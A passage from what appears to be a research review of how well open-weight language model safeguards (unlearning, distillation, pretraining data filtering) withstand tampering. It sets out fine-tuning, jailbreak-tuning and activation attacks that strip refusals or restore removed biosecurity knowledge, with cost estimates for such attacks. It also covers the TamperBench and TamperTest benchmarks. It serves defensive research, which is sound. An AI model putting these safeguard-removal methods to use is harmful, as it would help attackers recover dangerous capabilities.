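Some later studies also suggest that unlearning leaves knowledge in the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning attack to many unlearned models and recovered the most from the methods that had looked best beforehand. RMU on Zephyr-7B, which started near chance, regained about 28 points. Models that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing, as expected. It also found that further training sometimes only repairs a model that unlearning had broken, so a rising score does not always mean that hidden knowledge has come back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still describes the work of Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive evaluation of this kind and repeats its conclusion that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge.

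How well an unlearning method resists fine-tuning also depends on what data the attacker uses. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods in the same family as NPO are generally better at resisting further training on the forbidden subject, while methods that scramble activations are better at resisting fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Developers have begun to design unlearning methods to do well on Deeb and Roger's split. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method that removes the dominant components from each unlearning update before applying it. The researchers unlearned all the facts in their set from a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, retrained it on 80% of them for 100 passes through the data, and tested it on the remaining 20%. By their measure, CIR was 30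 times as robust as the older methods while barely affecting the model's performance on ordinary text. However, the biology set had only 144 questions, so the test used about 29 of them, and each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also uses Deeb and Roger's split. RMU combined with CIR scored 28.0% on the cybersecurity facts after unlearning and 50.5% after the attack, so adding CIR did not make RMU robust. The best combination for biosecurity used CIR with a different way of disrupting the model and a change to the directions that the training penalises. Its score rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is about what guessing gives, and the model still scored 64.5% on MMLU.

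None of the 2024 methods came near this result on pretrained facts, and it is the best evidence so far that unlearning a finished model might do more than hide knowledge. But the developers ran the attack themselves, as the developers of TAR and RepNoise did, and no one has yet re-tested the method the way Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested those two.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply to the pessimistic results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They accept that fine-tuning leaves knowledge in the old weights, so they propose discarding those weights. Their method relies on distillation, which means training one model (the student) to give the same predictions as another (the teacher). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

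"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" examines how much a model's outputs show about what it still knows. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained a second model, the oracle, on only the English half. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions almost exactly matched the oracle's on both English and Korean text. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

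A third model, started from random weights and trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies behaved alike, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what was in their weights before the copying started. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction and were meant to lose multiplication and division.

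Earlier tests of relearning speed lacked a baseline, and Deeb and Roger had objected that a count of training steps means little without one. The oracle in this design provides that baseline. The design also tests language and arithmetic, which are skills and so cannot be tested with independent facts.

A real developer has no oracle, since building one means training a new model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student is trained to match the teacher's useless predictions on Korean text, so it learns to perform badly on Korean without inheriting the teacher's weights, which still encode the language. With each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, the student relearned the unlearned skill far more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

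Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining did, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It mixes noise into the weights,

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

and then repairs the damaged model by distilling the unlearned one into it. N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to give up. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 only random weights remain. A larger α gave more resistance and needed more repair. At the strongest setting UNDO matched a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

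For a large model, 60–80% of the cost of pretraining is a lot of money. Companies that already plan to distill their models are probably the most likely to use the idea, because unlearning first would cost them little extra.

The clearest results come from very small models. Those in the language experiments had 100 million weights, about an eightieth of the size of the model that TAR protected. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, against seven kinds of attack. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They expect a developer with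 more computing power to do better, which is plausible, but they could not test it.

Restoring the knowledge that a model was meant to keep may be harder than hoped. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) studies a related procedure, which shrinks a model's weights and then retrains it, and reports that a limited amount of retraining brings back only part of that knowledge.

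How well the student turns out also depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student resisted relearning less well. *DUET* (2026), which describes another distillation method, reports a worse case, in which the student of a teacher badly damaged by crude unlearning lost much of its general knowledge and did not properly forget the target knowledge either.

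Even a perfectly distilled student would only match a model that had never seen the material, and that model can still learn it. Lee and colleagues' oracle, a model that had not seen Korean, learned it when they trained it on Korean. At most, distillation makes an attacker teach the subject from the beginning, which takes more data and computing than recovering hidden knowledge.

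## Models trained without the dangerous material

Pretraining data filtering directly produces the kind of model that Lee and colleagues used as their baseline. The developer removes dangerous documents from the training text, so the model should contain little dangerous knowledge for a few steps of fine-tuning to uncover. As with a distilled student, an attacker then needs both suitable texts and the computing power to train on them, whereas ten harmless passages had been enough against RMU.

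For this reason, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences currently available, and Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. But filtering is more demanding for developers than unlearning. They have to decide what counts as dangerous before training starts, and they may have to train the model again to correct a mistake. Filtering also cannot protect a model that is already public.

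### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than two billion weights.

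The filter starts with a list of technical terms that seldom appear in general writing. A large Llama model extracted them from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biosecurity forget set, and 6,178 remained after checking. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This takes little compute, and in a test it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but it also flagged many harmless ones. When the test included web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were relevant.

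A small text classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Running both stages over all the training data increased training compute by 0.83%.

The "strong" filter drops every flagged document without using the classifier, and it removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of training but uses the classifier in a final phase rich in scientific text. In that phase, the weak filter removed 5.0% of the documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

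### What the filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues first had to revise the biosecurity part of the WMDP test because many of its questions could be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models got at least half the questions right when they saw only the options. The group removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868. It also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

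| Model | Biosecurity, options shown | Biosecurity, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly changed, whereas TAR damaged it. The tests were all short questions, though. The group did not train its models to hold a conversation, so nobody checked whether they could write a sensible answer about harmless biology.

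The filtered models scored at or near chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the model trained with the strong filter still scored 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so the filter removed only about 42% of the measured knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The ordinary biology left in the training text may also have helped the models answer.

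Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biosecurity. It scored 52.8% on the full biosecurity test, while an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights scored 72.4%. These results therefore don't show how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise know much more.

### The 10,000-step attack

For comparison, the group protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues' comparison lists as representation rerouting. It also tried a variant that trains against simulated tampering with the model's activations. It left out TAR, which it considered compute-intensive and delicate, citing others' findings of damage. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well.

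The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (words and word fragments that a model reads). Two runs updated all the weights, and two used low-rank updates. The longest earlier attack in the group's survey ran for 3,000 steps, apart from two 5,000-step attacks that TAR's developers later dropped. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking.

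The filtered models' biosecurity scores also did not move when the group fine-tuned them for just as long on Wikipedia text, while circuit breaking quickly failed. TAR and representation noising had failed this kind of test, and the result is good evidence that the filtered models retain little hidden knowledge of the dangerous material.

Altering the filtered models' activations instead of their weights was a surprisingly effective attack. It raised scores on the version of the test that showed the answer options, but not on the version that hid them. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false biology and mixing the result into the training data, but this often raised the biosecurity scores.

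As with the 2024 methods, the people who built the defence also ran the attacks on it, and they plot the average of the four runs, not the worst. However, they chose attack data that favoured the attacker, since the filter's word list came from the same collection. They also released their models, so other groups can repeat the test.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous material that appears in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude write a question about each one. Each question was meant to be answerable from memory by an expert, but hard for anyone else without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. So filtering doesn't stop someone who can paste in the missing material or connect the model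 to a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely closed this gap, because it impairs the model's handling of dangerous text from any source. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model before supplying the abstract, and no combination of defences withstood that attack.

The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair reply for a small model answering one question about one abstract, but it would be weaker for a model that could gather fifty papers and work out how they fit together.

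### What 10,000 steps cost

An online commentator has put the price of the attack at about $200, without showing the calculation. The sum is simple:

cost = number of steps × processor-hours per step × price per processor-hour

O'Brien and colleagues report that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. It is unclear whether they mean each run or all four together. If they mean each run, one attack takes about 34 processor-hours, which costs about $170 at $5 an hour. That is about 1.7 cents a step, close to the commentator's figure.

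Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four runs. They estimate that one run that updates all the weights takes close to 10 processor-hours, which is about $50 at the same price, or half a cent a step.

The computing load offers a way to check. In their own training runs, O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 operations per weight per token, and each processor, an H100, managed 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the attack this gives

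8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ weights) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁹ operations

1.74 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 31,000 seconds, or 8.7 hours

The result supports the lower estimate, so $200 is probably three or four times too high for a single run. Training the model took about 15,600 processor-hours, or $78,000 at $5 an hour, and the attack used at most about 0.2% of that.

O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as an amount of fine-tuning that their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly what full recovery takes. If the first description is right, $50 is only a minimum. The estimates exclude failed runs and the skill needed to set up a run, although O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

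The largest unknown is how much the data costs. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training text to become the attacker's main difficulty, and cite a figure of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. This attack required less, because the forget set consists of published papers that someone had already collected. Dangerous instructions would be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless papers. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it does to the safeguard.

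### Does resistance grow with the model?

The same commentator wrote that there seemed to be no published measurements of how tamper-resistance changes with model size. Three studies from 2026 include such measurements, all on models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which read sequences of amino acids much as a language model reads words, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They left viral proteins out of some training sets, then fine-tuned the resulting models on the missing sequences until they matched models trained without the filtering. This took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million weights and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, so a model with 20 times as many weights took 32 to 83 times as many operations to restore. Even so, restoring the 3-billion-weight model cost only $47 to $79.

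Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared dropping whole documents with blanking out only the medical words and phrases. Both methods reduced medical ability more in larger models. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. When only the medical words and phrases were blanked out, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

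Both kinds of filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did, and their advantage grew with model size. Fine-tuning the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* used document filtering, so its more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking may depend on the subject, the test or the size of the model.

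*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) not only removes the medical documents but also brings some of them back as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that raises its error on medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's accuracy in predicting such articles.

| Weights | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | DETER |
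|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold, with little harm to general text prediction. With document filtering alone, the number of tokens an attacker needed fell slightly as the models grew, so the attacker needed more computing only because a larger model uses more for each token.

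All these amounts are small. By the formula above, processing 2.09 million tokens with a billion-weight model takes about half a minute on one H100. They are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning how they are written, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. On medical questions, DETER's two largest models remained worse than the models that relied on filtering alone, even after a much longer attack.

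If the 10,000-step attack needs the same number of tokens at any model size, attacking an open-weight model with a trillion weights would cost roughly $7,000. Such a model is about 145 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which cost about $50 each to attack. If the protein results carried over, the attack would cost more. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Their largest model is far too small to show whether this would happen.

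### Filtering for behaviour

Safety pretraining applies similar ideas to how a model behaves. In the best-known example, SafeLM, Maini and colleagues filtered out toxic and harmful text in general and inserted tags into unsafe passages so that the model would learn to recognise them (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025). According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes a rival method, the tags work much less well without a special procedure for generating text. That is a serious weakness for open weights, because people who run their own copy can leave the procedure out.

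O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of the SafeLM project's 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on filtered data and one not, on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and it was considerably easier to defeat with prompts that contained examples of compliance.

They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn either behaviour from almost anywhere in its training data. Their evidence for this comes from two small models, but TAR had also protected gaps in knowledge much better than refusals.

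However, leaving out knowledge does not necessarily make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

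### A different hope

The hope in 2024 was that some extra training could make a finished model safer to publish. Filtering cannot be applied to a finished model, so only companies that pretrain their own models can use it. It also protects only against particular subjects, and a filtered model still needs refusal training for everything else. But filtering has done better on the measure the 2024 papers emphasised, the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard can withstand. The revised claim for TAR was hundreds of steps, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance up to 10,000 without the loss of general ability. Other researchers have yet to test that result as thoroughly as Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR.

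According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published filtering experiments in August 2025. Rathi, also at Anthropic, and Radford have proposed that a company could offer the public a filtered model and keep a fully capable one for trusted users. This arrangement suits closed models better than open ones.

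Filtering also makes access to the dangerous data more important. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models became good at a family of viruses mainly by training on that family's own sequences, rather than by generalizing from others. They conclude that restricting access to such data might protect open models where filtering alone does not. Most existing protein data is already public, so a restriction would mainly help with data that has not yet been published.

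## Benchmarks that compare many models and defences

The 10,000 steps reported for *Deep Ignorance* and the hundreds claimed for TAR come from different attacks on different models, so they do not show how much better one defence is than the other. The whole field has this problem. For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) checked which of six common tests the developers of four well-known defences, including TAR, had used, and found that no two teams had used the same safety test. The teams also chose their own attacks, which tended to produce flattering results. *TamperBench* cites Casper and colleagues' observation that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had found resistance to several hundred at most.

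A benchmark tests every model with the same attacks and scores them all in the same way. Researchers published two tampering benchmarks in 2026.

### How TamperBench looks for an attack

TamperBench is a public toolkit from a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The team released it in February 2026 and presented the current version at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August.

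The main comparison covers 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Sixteen are ordinary releases from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families: eight base models, which have only been through pretraining, and the chat-trained version of each. The other five are versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model that other groups had protected and published. They are TAR, representation rerouting, and three less familiar methods:

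- LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal signals during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway.
- ReFAT simulates an attack on the signals behind refusal.
- CRL (contrastive representation learning) extends representation rerouting by making the signals for different harmful requests resemble each other.

The benchmark tests each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful material, and the last disturbs its internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. The benchmark measures whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering, not whether they have lost dangerous knowledge. Another language model scores from 0 to 1 the answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

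The search over attack settings is the main improvement on earlier tests. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the software runs 40 trials, using earlier results to choose the next settings. With 21 models and 8 attacks, that makes 6,720 fine-tuning runs. The attack on internal signals takes seven or eight times as much compute per run, so the team used fixed settings for it.

The reported score is the worst result that leaves the model useful:

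harm(model, attack) = largest H over the trials in which G_after ≥ 0.9 × G_before

H is the harm score, and G is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The condition on G keeps the search from picking models that have lost much of their general ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of the eight-billion-weight Qwen3 from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but its instructions are unlikely to be useful.

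MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% after tampering, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no such link, so an attacked model that mostly keeps its MMLU-Pro score may still lose the abilities that matter most for biological weapons.

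### Every model failed

Each of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack that left its general ability largely intact. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under their strongest attack. Mistral's chat model had one of the highest scores, at 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before any attack.

The most effective attack for 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request comes in a particular framing. It averaged 0.84 across the models, only slightly more than plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights (0.82) or low-rank fine-tuning (0.81), so an attacker could do nearly as well without knowing about jailbreak-tuning.

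Chat training had opposite effects in two model families. After the malicious attacks, the chat version of the four-billion-weight Qwen3 was less harmful than its base model, averaging 0.76 against 0.84, partly because it still refused more often. Llama's chat models were slightly more harmful than their base models because they refused about as often but wrote better answers when they complied.

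Small models also looked safer than they were because they were less capable. The smallest Qwen3 base model had an average score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, but after the attacks they refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The smallest model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### Where the 2024 defences stand

Three of the five protected models did no better than the Llama model they came from. The table compares the other two with the unprotected original.

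| | No defence | CRL | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | 45% | 45% | 18% |
| Harm after the strongest attack | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average harm after malicious attacks, second grader | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Refusals after malicious attacks | 10% | 9–13% | 38% |

TAR kept many more refusals than the others, and it appears successful on the average scores from a second automatic grader. But it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before the attacks began. Part of the loss came from a failure to follow instructions, since the model never gave the letter of an answer in 22% of its responses. When a language model graded the same responses for content, the score rose only to 24%.

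Hossain and colleagues also seem to have tested the TAR model trained to restrict biosecurity knowledge, because they compare its loss of ability with the loss that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for that use. That model was not trained to protect refusals, so the result is probably a poor guide to how well TAR can protect them when trained to do so.

The team also applied seven defences, including TAR and CRL, to three models with eight billion weights, using the default settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the Llama chat model's average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences produced harm scores within 0.04 of those of the undefended chat models. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and the models'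 harm scores were still 0.70 or higher.

Some of this may be due to the rebuilt versions. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data lowered MMLU-Pro scores as much as CTRL did, so CTRL's recipe may only need adjusting. A defence's developers could fairly ask for a retest with their own settings, except on the five published models, which their own teams trained.

Small differences in the ranking also mean little. FAR.AI called Triplet the strongest defence in a February 2026 summary on its page about Saad Hossain, who led the study. Triplet is another name for CRL, whose average harm after malicious attacks is 0.85 in the August paper, the same as with no defence. CRL does help against accidents. After fine-tuning on harmless text, its average harm was 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model.

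TamperBench does not include RMU or representation noising. RMU suppresses knowledge rather than willingness to answer, so a refusal test would have been of little use for evaluating it.

### The study in the August news

News reports in late August 2026 said that researchers in an international study, TamperBench, had broken the safeguards of every open-weight model they tested. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (25 August 2026) calls the 21 models some of the most popular, and the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them leading ones.

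It is fair to call these models "popular" but generous to call them "leading". The list omits R1, Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and its 21 entries derive from eight base models. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two bigger models. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful data, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight models in the same families. Size gave no protection in that test, and I see no reason to expect that it would in the largest models, which the study did not test.

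The university also warned of mass disinformation, email scams and instructions for making hazardous chemicals. TamperBench's harm scores, like the grades in the 2023 experiment, do not measure whether the instructions would work.

### TamperTest and its integral

In the ICLR workshop paper *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object that most evaluations, including TamperBench, measure a model only before and after an attack. A model whose safeguards fail at step 400 is harder to break than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, but these evaluations don't distinguish them if both end in the same state.

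Their benchmark therefore tests the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. It tracks two numbers. Safety, S(t), is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after t steps. Capability, C(t), is its average accuracy on three general tests, including MMLU. The tamper resistance integral combines them:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

T is the length of the attack. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a model must be both useful and safe to score well. Dahlgren and Muhamed's reported scores are all below 0.4, which is possible only if they also divide the integral by T, so the example below does the same.

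Two invented models, A and B, both start with a WMDP score of 25% and a capability of 60%, so S × C is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 for each. The attack raises both WMDP scores to 60% without affecting capability, so S × C falls to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. A's safeguards fail almost at once, while B's last until step 400.

| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
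| Model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

A before-and-after comparison can't tell them apart. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area by 500 gives

A: (½ × 0.45 + 4 × 0.24 + ½ × 0.24) ÷ 5 = 0.261

B: (½ × 0.45 + 4 × 0.45 + ½ × 0.24) ÷ 5 = 0.429

The difference is real but may not matter to an attacker. B's extra 400 steps would cost about $2 at the half cent a step estimated for the attack on *Deep Ignorance*.

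Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way. These are five of them:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no tamper defence (ranked first) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tamper defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (ranked last) | 0.145 |

The paper's text gives TAR 0.161 instead, which would still put it last.

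Oddly, an undefended model tops this ranking of tamper resistance. The integral rewards a high S × C throughout the attack, whether or not anything resisted it, so a model that started with little biosecurity knowledge for its general ability will do well. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, but did not test, that Phi-3-Mini benefits from its carefully made synthetic training data, much as filtered models benefit from the removal of documents from theirs.

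They also conclude that LAT outperforms the undefended Llama, but the gap is 0.005, so the two are effectively tied. The undefended model's score moved by 0.022 when they changed only the number of examples in each training step. With 100 questions per test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

TAR came last because its capability averaged only 0.144 over the attack, while its safety averaged 0.917. That safety score is suspiciously high, because random guessing on four-option questions would score only 0.75. TAR therefore answered less accurately than chance, most likely because it failed to give valid answers. TamperBench found the same problem.

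Tamirisa and colleagues would probably call the ranking unfair, because they see breakage under attack as the attacker's problem, whereas the integral counts it against the defence. But breakage can also harm honest users who fine-tune the model. The more serious weakness is that TamperTest uses the same learning rate and updates all the weights in every attack. Unlike TamperBench, it does not search for better settings, and it omits the low-rank attacks that beat TAR in 2024.

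### What passing would prove

If a benchmark breaks a safeguard, the safeguard is breakable, and no later result can change that. Surviving the benchmark proves much less, because the safeguard has only held against the attacks that someone thought to include and the settings that the search happened to try. Suppose that 1% of the possible settings would defeat some defence. Forty trials chosen at random would miss all of them with probability

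0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

TamperBench's search should do better than random, since it learns from earlier trials, but it can still miss.

Developers can also tune a defence to the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings of a defence called Booster that best resisted a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. On Qwen3, the tuned defence cut the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would look impressive if reported alone. But after full-strength low-rank fine-tuning, every version of the defence they tried scored 0.82 or higher. The tuning might still help when a little harmful data accidentally gets into an otherwise harmless set.

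Fine-tuning accounts for eight of TamperBench's nine attacks and all of TamperTest's, but it is only one of the eight kinds of change that Tse and colleagues say a worst-case test should cover. They add that ordinary tests, which only put questions to the released model, give a lower bound on what a malicious user could make it do. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of three open-weight models, defences designed to withstand fine-tuning may not hold against changes that need no training.

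Even a count of fine-tuning steps can mislead, because two sets of weights can give identical answers but respond differently to further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) reports that changing an unfiltered model's weights in this way reproduced, with little effort, the apparent resistance of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Although the altered model had been trained on the dangerous documents, a benchmark that timed its recovery would have rated it about as durable as a model never trained on them.

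## Mathematical arguments about how far fine-tuning can be slowed

Several groups have tried to work out mathematically how much a safeguard can slow fine-tuning, because a proof could cover attacks that no benchmark includes. Even a safeguard with such a proof cannot stop an attacker with enough compute from training a model without safeguards instead, a limit that Tamirisa and colleagues accepted in TAR's threat model.

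### The ceiling on cost

An attacker will take whichever route is cheapest:

cost of misuse = the smallest of (undoing the safeguard, building a comparable model, finding an unprotected one)

A safeguard can raise only the first of these costs. The second may be well below the price of pretraining, because an attacker can distill an existing model into a new one. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* notes that even if nobody could modify a model's weights, an attacker could modify a distilled copy, which would not inherit whatever made the original's weights hard to train. The paper proposes a defence that scrambles the model's ranking of possible next words, so that a model distilled from it learns little. The third cost is close to zero if someone has already released a suitable model.

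A defence can therefore only make an attack more expensive, up to the cost of retraining the model, and existing defences are far below that limit. Based on the estimated costs of training a *Deep Ignorance* model and of attacking it for 10,000 steps, the attack would have to be about 1,500 times more expensive before retraining became cheaper. *Deep Ignorance* notes that 10,000 steps is not very large in absolute terms.

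### Four conditions that pull against each other

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence would have to achieve. They call a model immunized if it meets these conditions:

- Resistance: the defender sets a threshold for acceptable harmfulness. Strong resistance means that no amount of fine-tuning takes the model past it. Weak resistance means that getting past it takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
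- Stability: before any attack, the model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- Generalization: the protection holds against harmful data that the defender never saw, either from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from a different one.
- Trainability: honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data, to about the same level in about the same number of steps.

The last condition is optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected. But the researchers expected people with harmless aims to try to undo a defence that blocked all training.

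Each condition is easy to meet on its own. For example, overwriting the weights with noise gives resistance without stability, and blocking all fine-tuning gives resistance and generalization but no trainability.

Getting all four is hard because training a model on vaccine research and training it on dangerous virology change the weights in similar ways, so a defender who wants to slow only the second has to define in advance which data counts as dangerous. If the definition is narrow, attackers can train on data it doesn't cover, as they could with RepNoise, but a broad definition also slows legitimate training, such as a clinic fine-tuning a model on its own notes.

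Immunization has generalized poorly when the attack changes. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, mainly on models that generate or classify images. They varied the attack's harmful data, adaptation method and starting weights one at a time. In many cases, the immunized model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as the unprotected one.

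The 2024 framework also assumes that the attacker has enough harmful data and is limited only by compute. Counting training steps therefore leaves out any protection that comes from such data being hard to collect.

### Steep curves and small steps

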